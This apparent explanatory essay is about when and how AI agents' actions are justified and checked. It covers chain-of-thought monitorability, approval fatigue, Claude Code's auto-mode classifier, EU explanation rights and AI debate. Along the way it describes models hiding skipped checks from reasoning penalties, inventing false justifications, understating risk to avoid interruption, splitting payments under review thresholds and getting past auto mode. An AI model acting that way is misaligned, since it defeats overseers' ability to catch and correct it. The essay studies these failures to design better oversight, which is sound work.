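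Models in those tests may suspect that they are being evaluated. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI looked for signs of this suspicion in models' reasoning. In one test, six models expressed it in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in the sessions of real coding work that OpenAI analysed. A model that behaves well and reasons in an easily monitored way during a test may therefore not do so when working on a firm's database.

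The decline does not seem limited to Astra. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report from UK AISI's testing that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better performance without written reasoning to more accurate text prediction after pretraining and to some changes in architecture. It links greater controllability to reinforcement learning and to training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

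Several safety experts in Fortune (2026) also worried about model architecture. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. The experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until humans could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all.

### Rewarding reasons that look good

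A developer who dislikes what a model writes in its chain of thought could penalise that text during training. But the model can avoid the penalty by changing either its behaviour or its description of that behaviour, and changing the description is often easier.

Suppose training gives the database agent 10 points for skipping a slow but important check and finishing quickly, and 7 for running the check and finishing later. The developer then adds a 5-point penalty whenever the agent admits in its reasoning that it skipped the check.

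| What the agent does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the check | 7 | 7 |
| Skips it and admits this | 10 | 5 |
| Skips it and gives a harmless-sounding reason | 10 | 10 |

Penalizing an agent for admitting that it skipped a check gives it a reason to hide the skip, which it otherwise wouldn't have. The highest reward then goes to an agent that still skips the check but no longer admits it. The developer sees fewer worrying reasons and may conclude that the training worked. Penalizing the skip itself would avoid this, but the developer would need a way to detect skips without relying on the agent's reasoning.

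This is why many developers try not to grade the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, companies prefer not to train it to "look nice". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warned that monitorability may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their choices affect it. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model can think without punishment, and its researchers aim to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure on it.

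Leaving the chain of thought ungraded removes only one source of pressure on it. Exame reports that when Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, the models often invented false justifications, although the reward was for the choice. OpenAI warns that a model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-reward answers. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, yet Astra still became harder to monitor.

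The explanation written for the user is harder to protect, because developers normally train models to give answers that people find helpful. A firm could make this worse by training its agent on managers' ratings of its justifications, since such ratings may favour one-sided arguments, as they did in the study with exam questions. Rewarding the agent for citing records that exist and support its claim would be safer, because that depends less on how convincing the manager finds the text.

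*Monitorability Is Trainable* tries a different kind of reward, based on the mutual information between the chain of thought and the model's own output:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

*C* is the chain of thought and *Y* is the output. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the chain of thought, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If an agent's output is safe half the time and unsafe half the time, *H*(*Y*) is one bit. Reading a chain of thought that always reveals which it will be reduces the uncertainty to zero, but a reassuring paragraph that appears equally often in both cases doesn't reduce it at all.

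This training uses no monitor and no labels for good and bad behaviour, so it does not directly reward a model for fooling a particular monitor. But it rewards reasoning that predicts the output, and a false reason can do that too. If the agent blamed the network every time it postponed a table, and at no other time, the excuse would predict the delay perfectly, but the manager still wouldn't know about the failed checks.

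## Choosing which actions must be justified

A justification is worth requesting if the harm it should prevent is greater than its cost. For a single action, a firm can compare the two with a simple rule and ask for a justification when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, and *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. *d* is how much the justification raises the chance that the overseer stops a wrong action. *c* is the cost of producing, reading and checking the justification.

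Suppose *c* is $2, most of which pays for two minutes of the manager's time, and *d* is 0.5. Copying a routine batch of records has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, and a mistake costs $50 to repair. Justifying the copy saves 0.001 × 50 × 0.5 = $0.025 on average, so the justification isn't worth requesting. Justifying all 396 routine actions would cost $792 and prevent about $10 of losses. Erasing the old database has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and could cost the firm $100,000, so justifying that saves 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.5 = $500 on average.

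These estimates can be rough. The chance of error in the routine copy would have to be 80 times higher before a justification was worth $2. Even if the firm had overestimated the risk of the erasure by a factor of 200, the justification would still be worth requesting. Accuracy matters more for actions between these extremes, such as leaving out 30 apparent duplicates.

The hardest quantity to estimate is *d*, because it depends on what the overseer would have noticed anyway. If the manager would stop 40 per cent of wrong erasures after reading only the approval prompt, and 60 per cent after reading a justification, *d* is 0.2. When Hossain and colleagues showed people full details and logs, approvals of forbidden actions fell from 55 to 32.5 per cent, so *d* was about 0.23. Participants using the redesigned web-agent interface caught no more errors than before, so *d* was about zero.

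*d* can also be negative. People checking facts about threatened animals accepted far more wrong entries when given an AI's explanation than when given the full article. Explanations like those would not be worth having in place of the source, even if they took no effort to produce or read.

The rule also leaves out the harm from stopping a correct action. If a needless delay costs $200, and the justification makes the manager stop one more correct action in every hundred, each request costs about $2 more.

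### When attention runs out

The rule treats each request separately, but they all use the same overseer's attention. Approval fatigue therefore lowers *d* as requests accumulate, until review becomes what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls reflexive. The computer scientist Ian Foster treats supervising many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), he argues that a policy for involving a human must balance the burden of interruption against the risk of letting the agent proceed.

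An overseer can rank actions by how much each minute of review should save, then require justifications from the top of the list down until their attention runs out. The figures below are invented, and some checks take longer than others.

| Action | Expected saving (*p* × *L* × *d*) | Minutes to review | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the hosting contract | 0.01 × $20,000 × 0.5 = $100 | 1 | $100 |
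| Leave out 30 apparent duplicates | 0.1 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $160 | 2 | $80 |
| Erase the old database | 0.01 × $100,000 × 0.5 = $500 | 10 | $50 |
| Erase the old backups | 0.01 × $30,000 × 0.5 = $150 | 5 | $30 |
| Email every customer | 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.5 = $50 | 2 | $25 |
| Copy a routine batch | 0.001 × $50 × 0.5 = $0.025 | 2 | $0.01 |

If the manager can concentrate for only 18 minutes, reviewing the first four actions takes all of that time. The email goes out without a justification. Reviewing it would save $50 for $2 of the manager's time, but the manager would have to give up part of a more valuable review.

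The most valuable review may also come last, when the manager is already tired. The firm could hold the request to erase the old database until the next morning and pay for another day of hosting.

A firm also needs to know when its reviewers' attention is running out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either pattern could have an innocent cause, such as growing familiarity with the task, but both are easy to measure.

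Asking too often also makes attacks easier. Using the same assumed fatigue curve as before and a reviewing capacity of 25, Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the automated guard sent 88 per cent of harmless actions to the reviewer, the attacker needed only 50 harmless actions to succeed 40 per cent of the time. When the guard sent 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attack succeeded roughly 80 per cent of the time under either policy. Turan proposes a guard that requests reviews based on their expected benefit and the reviewer's remaining attention, but has not built one.

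### Who estimates the risk

The rule needs a value for *p*, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that the system that took an action may also write the explanation and confidence statement used to justify it. In the database job, the agent left out the 30 records because it believed they were duplicates, and it would probably have reported a low chance of error for the same reason. An agent rewarded in training for finishing quickly might also learn to report low risks to avoid interruptions.

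A firm can instead estimate *p* from its records. If 3 of the last 30 attempts to remove duplicates went wrong, 10 per cent is a reasonable starting point, regardless of the agent's own assessment of the current attempt. But records take time to build up, and they are little help in judging an unusual action of a familiar type.

Asking people to rate the risk doesn't settle the matter either, because they may disagree. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 coding actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

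κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is how often the reviewers agree, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, if the reviewers agree 71 per cent of the time and would agree 40 per cent of the time by chance, κ is 0.31/0.6, or about 0.52, which is the value Turan found. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the 125 actions safe and would have stopped the other 38. The cautious reviewer considered only 45 safe and would have stopped 80.

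The reviewers were simulated, so human reviewers might agree more or less. But most of the disagreement was about how much risk to tolerate, which more information about an action would not resolve. A firm should therefore decide in advance how much it would pay to avoid each kind of loss, so that the answer doesn't depend on who is reviewing.

The penalties assigned to different mistakes can determine the whole policy. Turan set a penalty of 1 for a needless review, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through a forbidden one. Ignoring fatigue, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost every action to the reviewer. Turan chose the ratio of 50 to 1 and notes that a less extreme one would have led to fewer reviews. The guard's poor judgement also contributed, since it could catch every dangerous action only by stopping nearly all the safe ones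 too.

### Harm from a sequence of harmless steps

Even with good estimates, the rule can miss a danger that arises only from several actions together. The 30 missing records, for instance, were harmless until the agent erased the old database. Foster observes that an agent's failure may result from a series of decisions that each looked reasonable at the time.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, builds an argument for regulation on this problem. His concern is human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, but the reasoning also applies to smaller losses:

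1. Developers can exclude actions that are dangerous on their own, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
2. A series of acceptable actions can still move the world into a condition where the next ordinary action is unsafe.
3. Nobody can observe the whole condition of the world, or list every feature of it that would warn of a catastrophe.
4. An agent's actions are much easier to observe, so regulators should limit the sequences of actions it may take without supervision.

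In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. It must then consult a human. Developers would have to tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take unsupervised, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. They could count only actions with real effects, such as sending a message, and not each word of the agent's reasoning.

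Osogami concedes that the length of a sequence does not directly measure its risk, but argues that longer sequences make more outcomes possible, including dangerous ones. An agent with ten possible actions can combine them in 1,000 ways over three steps and in a million ways over six. This growth also makes the safety evidence he calls for hard to obtain. At 20 steps there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, so developers could test only a tiny sample and would have to assume that the rest were similar. Osogami also has no solution for agents that each stay within their own limit but by chance cause harm together.

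A cap determines when the overseer asks for an explanation, but the overseer still has to choose what to ask about. If the database agent had to stop after every 50 actions, the manager would have seven chances to intervene before the end of the job. But reviewing only the latest 50 actions each time might not reveal the missing records. The manager would do better to ask what has changed since the job began and which records now exist in only one place.

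The firm can also correct its estimate of *p* for the final erasure. Suppose each of the 396 routine actions has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has gone wrong is

1 − 0.999<sup>396</sup> ≈ 0.33

The erasure would make any uncorrected mistake permanent, so there is up to a one in three chance that it causes some loss, even though each earlier action was very safe. If a typical loss were only $1,000, a justification with a *d* of 0.5 would still save up to $164. The justification should therefore cover everything the erasure makes permanent, not just the agent's permission to erase.

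### Stakes, doubt, chance and complaints

A firm that cannot estimate all these quantities needs a simpler way to choose. The most obvious is to require justification for high-stakes actions, which an overseer can often recognise without trusting the agent's assessment. Foster argues that agents should need stronger justification for irreversible actions. Shi and DiFranzo also want checks on actions that affect people other than the user.

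In a review of 63 public papers and documents about agents, 37 clearly described records of what the agents did, but only 6 clearly described the points at which someone could step in. Developers may have controls they don't describe publicly, so this doesn't show that such checks are rare. But an outsider usually can't tell whether an agent will stop before an important action.

If only high-stakes actions must be justified, an agent can avoid giving a justification by splitting a large action into smaller ones. For example, if a firm requires a justification for every payment above $1,000, the agent can make ten payments of $900 without giving one. A limit on the total prevents this particular workaround, but the firm has to foresee it.

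An agent's uncertainty about an action is a good reason to ask for a justification, because doing so can catch mistakes with lower stakes. If the agent had noticed that some of the "duplicates" had different dates of birth, it could have asked the manager before leaving them out. This method fails when the agent is confidently wrong, so confidence is a poor reason to skip a justification.

Random selection is a poor way to find a single mistake, since checking 20 of 400 actions gives only a 5 per cent chance of picking the one bad action. It is better for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, because the agent has no influence over which actions the overseer checks. But even if all 20 checked actions are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Getting that limit down to 1 per cent would take about 300 checks without an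 error.

Random checks can also discourage false reports. Economists who study costly verification ask how to keep people honest when checking every report would cost too much. Suppose an agent gains *g* from a false report that nobody checks and loses *F* if a check exposes it. If the overseer checks a share *q* of reports, lying doesn't pay when *qF* is greater than (1 − *q*)*g*, which means

*q* > *g* / (*g* + *F*)

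If *g* is 3 and *F* is 27, the overseer needs to check just over one report in ten. If a check exposes a false report only half the time, the overseer has to check more than one in five. A larger penalty reduces the number of checks needed but also makes a mistaken accusation more harmful.

This reasoning assumes that the agent responds to penalties. A deployed language model pays no fines, so the calculation applies most directly to training, where a developer can reduce the reward for a false report. It could also apply to the company that supplies the agent, if the contract includes penalties. In either case, the firm should commit to a rate of checks in advance. Once reports become honest, checks no longer uncover false ones and look like a waste of money, but dropping them would restore the incentive to lie.

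The remaining option is to require an explanation only when somebody asks for one. This works only if the overseer suspects a problem in time. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, note that a doctor who gives no reasons for a diagnosis can usually supply them later, whereas an AI system that has deleted its records cannot. A firm that wants explanations on request must therefore pay to keep records of every action, including the many that nobody will ask about.

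For the database job, a sensible policy would combine these methods. The agent would justify irreversible actions and any step it was unsure about, the manager would check a few others at random, and the firm would keep records of everything.

### Where the law draws the line

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that society cannot demand an explanation for every decision, because explanations "are not free". A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Newly qualified doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior ones, while experienced doctors usually don't. In terms of the rule, *p* falls as a doctor gains experience, and *c* rises because the doctor's time becomes more valuable.

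They identify three conditions under which people generally expect an explanation:

- the decision affects someone other than the person who made it
- it would be useful to know about an error, for instance because the victim could receive compensation
- there is some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur.

No single condition is decisive. If an injury is serious and a court could put it right, weak evidence of error may be enough to justify demanding an explanation, much as a large *L* can make up for a small *p*. But US law doesn't follow this pattern consistently. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, while nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. One argument for exempting juries is that jurors who had to answer to the public might favour popular verdicts over legally correct ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended that AI systems meet,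 for now, the same standard of explanation as humans.

European law gives more weight to how a decision affects a person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The person affected can request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, but the parties continued to dispute what the company had to disclose.

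The CJEU decided that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. According to Data Protection Hub's summary of the judgment, the company must give this explanation instead of disclosing the algorithm. MLex (2025) reports that if a company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

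The woman's right to an explanation did not depend on weighing its cost against its benefit, and the cost rule could easily have denied her one. Suppose losing the contract cost her €120, the assessment had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and an explanation had a 50 per cent chance of getting a mistake corrected. The expected saving would be €0.60, less than two minutes of someone's time would usually cost.

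The same right could apply to an agent that refused a customer credit without human involvement, but would not normally apply to one copying records. The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Two further provisions of the EU AI Act concern systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't require a justification for every action. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, they request this explanation from the organisation using the system, not its developer.

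The start dates for these duties have changed. Under the amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education and credit assessment. It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes partly to late technical standards, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

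Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it was not postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Many agents may fall outside these duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely on their own. The database agent would probably not be high-risk, so the firm would have to decide for itself when to demand a justification.

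### Reasons owed to the people affected

A firm that applies the cost rule may count only its own losses. In the phone case, the company would lose a small monthly payment, while the customer might be unable to get a phone contract at all. Also counting her loss would improve the calculation, but the company could still refuse her an explanation because giving one would cost slightly more than it was expected to save.

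One argument for giving her reasons anyway is that the decision affects her, she did not choose the system that made it, and she cannot challenge its grounds without knowing them. On this view, the company owes her an explanation even if it probably won't reveal a mistake. The GDPR's preamble supports part of this argument by listing an explanation alongside the right to challenge an automated decision.

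Shi and DiFranzo argue that a complete record of an agent's actions is not enough if the people affected cannot use it. Those people may need to know what the agent did to them, who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and how to get a mistake corrected. Only one of the 63 papers and documents clearly described a way to challenge an agent's action.

The main objection is that a duty to explain can harm the people it is meant to protect. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that requiring explanations may rule out a more accurate system whose decisions nobody can reduce to understandable factors. Many patients would prefer a correct diagnosis to a well-explained one. The GDPR's preamble also states that data protection is not an absolute right. These are good reasons to limit the duty, but they don't show that it should disappear whenever an explanation does more harm than good.

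The duty need not take much of the overseer's attention, because the affected person reads the explanation. Before erasing the old database, the agent could write to each of the 30 customers, at a total cost of a few cents. It would tell them that it had treated their record as a duplicate because another customer had the same email address, and explain how to object. A married couple who shared an email address would see the mistake at once, whereas the manager might have missed it. The firm would still have to make sure that the stated reason was the real one, since a false reason would not help customers challenge the decision.

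## Letting other AI systems check the justifications

The operations manager can pass some of the reading to other AI systems. One system might review each action as the agent proposes it and involve the manager only when something looks wrong. Or two systems might debate a long justification until they narrow their disagreement to a single step, and the manager would read only that step.

### How auto mode reviews an action

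Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the paid testers did, reviews actions one at a time. An engineering post by Anthropic explains how an early version worked. A model called the classifier, at that time Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether an action may go ahead, but many actions never reach it:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
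2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run, since the user can review them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If that verdict is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get round the block.

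After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops and asks the user. The early version ended the run if no user was present. Now the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation.

The classifier has more than 20 rules about what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing review. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, and an action can serve the user's goal without being authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

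An instruction to "finish the migration" should not authorize the database agent to erase the old backups. Under the current rules, the manager would have to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The approval would cover one action unless the manager made it a standing approval.

Anthropic measured errors in both directions:

| Test | Quick verdict alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
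| Actions blocked in 10,000 from ordinary work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, out of 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data allowed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates for real actions, auto mode would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would be false alarms, which is a good reason to send blocked actions back to the agent instead of to the manager. Each false alarm then usually leads to one more attempt.

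The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

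### Why the classifier does not read the agent's reasons

Auto mode gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes everything the agent writes about those actions, including its explanations. The classifier therefore checks the actions without receiving any justification for them from the agent.

Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. Auto mode also withholds the results of the agent's commands, because they might include instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

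The case for withholding explanations holds even when the agent is honest. The database agent believed that the 30 records were duplicates, so it would have called them duplicates in its explanation. Reading this would have given a checker another reason to agree but no new evidence.

When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's messages and the command results, the classifier did worse on the set of real dangerous actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. This is useful evidence, though Anthropic gives no figures. It also describes adding both kinds of material together, so the explanations may not have caused the decline. A version that saw only the actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

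OpenAI, by contrast, found that monitors usually do better when they can read the chain of thought, but its monitors had a different task. They had to detect things such as a hint's influence on an answer, which may not show in the action itself, whereas auto mode has to decide whether the user authorised a command. Anthropic considers the two kinds of check complementary, since an agent may conceal its reasons for a harmful action or reveal bad intentions behind a harmless-looking one.

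### What the classifier misses without context

Withholding the results of commands deprives the classifier of relevant information. If an agent deletes a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. In the database job, a failed record count would appear only in a command's result, so the classifier could not take it into account when the agent asked to erase the old database.

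An approver may also learn little about what a command does from reading its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a command that deletes temporary files in one project but source code in another, because its effect depends on a separate file of instructions. They built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. They then varied what an AI approver could see.

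| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and lists what changed. If the approver objects, Caper restores the earlier state. The full dialogue reduced harm but made the approver block even more of the harmless twins. Seeing the effects let the approver tell harmful cases from their harmless twins. Adding the dialogue to that evidence did not help and may have made things worse. However, each system attempted each task only once, so chance could explain part of the difference.

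These tasks favour Caper because Wu and colleagues designed them around hidden changes to files, which a list of changed files exposes. On other tasks, the approver would need to see the user's request to know whether the user wanted something deleted. The method also can't test an action whose effects leave the isolated copy. The firm could rehearse a database conversion this way, but not an email to every customer, because sending it can't be undone.

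Auto mode did poorly on the same tasks. 62.7 per cent of them ended in harm, compared with 71.6 per cent when nothing checked the agent. But Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so this is not the error rate of the product Anthropic ships.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. For example, Claude Code now checks whether a project contains unsaved work before running a command that would discard it, and shows the classifier the result. This result comes from the software, not the agent's account, so it gives the classifier information it lacked without giving the agent another chance to persuade it.

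### Willison's reservations

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections are non-deterministic, so the same check may give different verdicts on different occasions. He also pointed out that the default rules let an agent install the outside software listed in a project's files, even if an attacker has tampered with it.

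Willison prefers a sandbox that places fixed restrictions on files and network connections. The security researcher Johann Rehberger later reported getting past auto mode in 80 per cent of attempts. Willison (2026) noted in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few of these runs the classifier then blocked the agent from stopping the harmful program.

A sandbox still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide what to allow inside it. The database agent needs access to the old database to copy it, but a sandbox that gives full access would also let the agent erase it. Read-only access until the final day would prevent that without anyone judging the agent's reasons.

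### Two systems argue about a long justification

In debate, an opposing AI system looks for mistakes in a justification. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise work they could not judge directly. Prover-verifier games instead train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

Suppose the agent claims that every customer's balance stayed the same when the database was moved. It supports this with a calculation of 1,000 steps, each of which adds an entry to a running total or subtracts an entry from it. Step 618 mistakenly adds a $90 refund that it should have subtracted. If the manager reads 10 steps at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 1 per cent. The manager would have to read 500 steps for a 50 per cent chance.

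Now suppose a second AI system, the critic, repeats the calculation and disputes the result:

1. The agent states its running total after step 500. The critic has the same total, so it says that the mistake comes later.
2. The agent states its total after step 750. The critic has a different total, so the mistake must lie between steps 501 and 750.
3. They keep halving the disputed part. It shrinks from 1,000 steps to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

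After ten rounds, the manager reads only step 618, with the totals before and after it. At one minute per step, reading the whole calculation would have taken 16 hours and 40 minutes. A calculation of 2,000 steps would need only one more round.

The critic gains nothing by inventing a mistake, because the halving then ends at a step that the manager finds correct. An honest critic can always expose an agent that defends a false result, because at least one half of the disputed part must contain a false step and the critic can choose that half every time.

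*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that a fixed number of human judgements can settle a debate between two AI systems, however many steps the task takes. The result covers problems that someone could solve by following instructions, some of which call for human judgement. If following the instructions takes *T* steps, an honest debater can win with work proportional to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than doing the task once, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

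In their simplest version, the agent writes out every step and the critic points straight at the false one, so no halving is needed. The result rests on several assumptions:

- A person with enough time could have checked the whole argument.
- The debaters can accurately predict how people would judge any step.
- The human judgements are themselves correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some kinds of step.
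- If people's judgements vary, small variations must not add up to a different conclusion.

They make the last condition precise with a number *K*. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K*ε. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*². For the debate to save much effort, *K* has to be well below the square root of *T*, which is about 32 for a 1,000-step argument. An argument that relies on hundreds of doubtful judgements may not qualify.

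A fixed number of judgements can also be very large. With *K* equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million human judgements for each disputed step. Those constants are there to make a mathematical proof work, and a practical system would presumably use far fewer judgements, but the theorem does not show how few would be enough.

The plan also uses these human judgements mainly in training. After deployment, the models still debate, but no person judges the result. The user trusts the agent's answer unless the critic objects. A firm that wants its manager to settle disputes between the agent and the critic would have to add that step and pay for the manager's time.

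### Mistakes that nobody can locate

The critic in the example could find step 618 because it could repeat the calculation. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks a claim into parts so that everyone can tell something is wrong but nobody can find where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing which smaller numbers divide it, and no known method can find those divisors quickly.

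A dishonest debater can therefore claim that such a number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and say that no range contains a divisor. The critic knows that one of these statements is false, but to identify it, the critic would have to find a divisor, which may be practically impossible. If it guesses, it will probably pick a true statement and lose the debate. Obfuscated arguments also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

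The 2023 result avoids this problem by requiring the agent to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. This saves the manager's time but not the agent's, and it doesn't work for arguments too long to write out.

The 2025 paper proposes a different game. A prover breaks its claim into parts, and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses a part to examine and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller parts until human judgement settles the last one. The prover earns points only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it earns more when the error is larger.

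Suppose the prover breaks a false claim into four parts. One part is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can give each part a 75 per cent chance of being true and still be certain that the whole claim is false. The part the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake again among four smaller parts, the error falls to about 6 points. The prover gains little because it doesn't know where the mistake is.

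This protection against false arguments also makes the game reject some true ones. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answer to every part and its argument is stable. An argument is stable to degree ρ if changing each part's answer with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Overturning a random quarter of those favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten parts that must all be true, ρ is 10, because one failure anywhere defeats it. The game saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts. It therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence better than it suits the chain of 1,000 sums.

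The amount of computation the estimator needs also grows very quickly with the number of parts at each stage. The proof's bound includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* parts, which is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similarly efficient methods that need only one prover and no opponent.

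These results are theorems about ideal debaters, so they don't show how well a tired manager would judge a disputed step. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, most experiments on debate have used language models as both judges and debaters, with some positive signs. The closest human evidence from 2026 is the exam-question study, in which people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. But nobody in that study replied to the other side or narrowed the dispute to one step, so it tested only part of the idea.

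### Who oversees the checker

One objection is that the checker is also an AI system, so somebody has to oversee it too. If the manager reviews each of its decisions, the firm saves nothing, and if a third AI system reviews them, that system needs an overseer as well.

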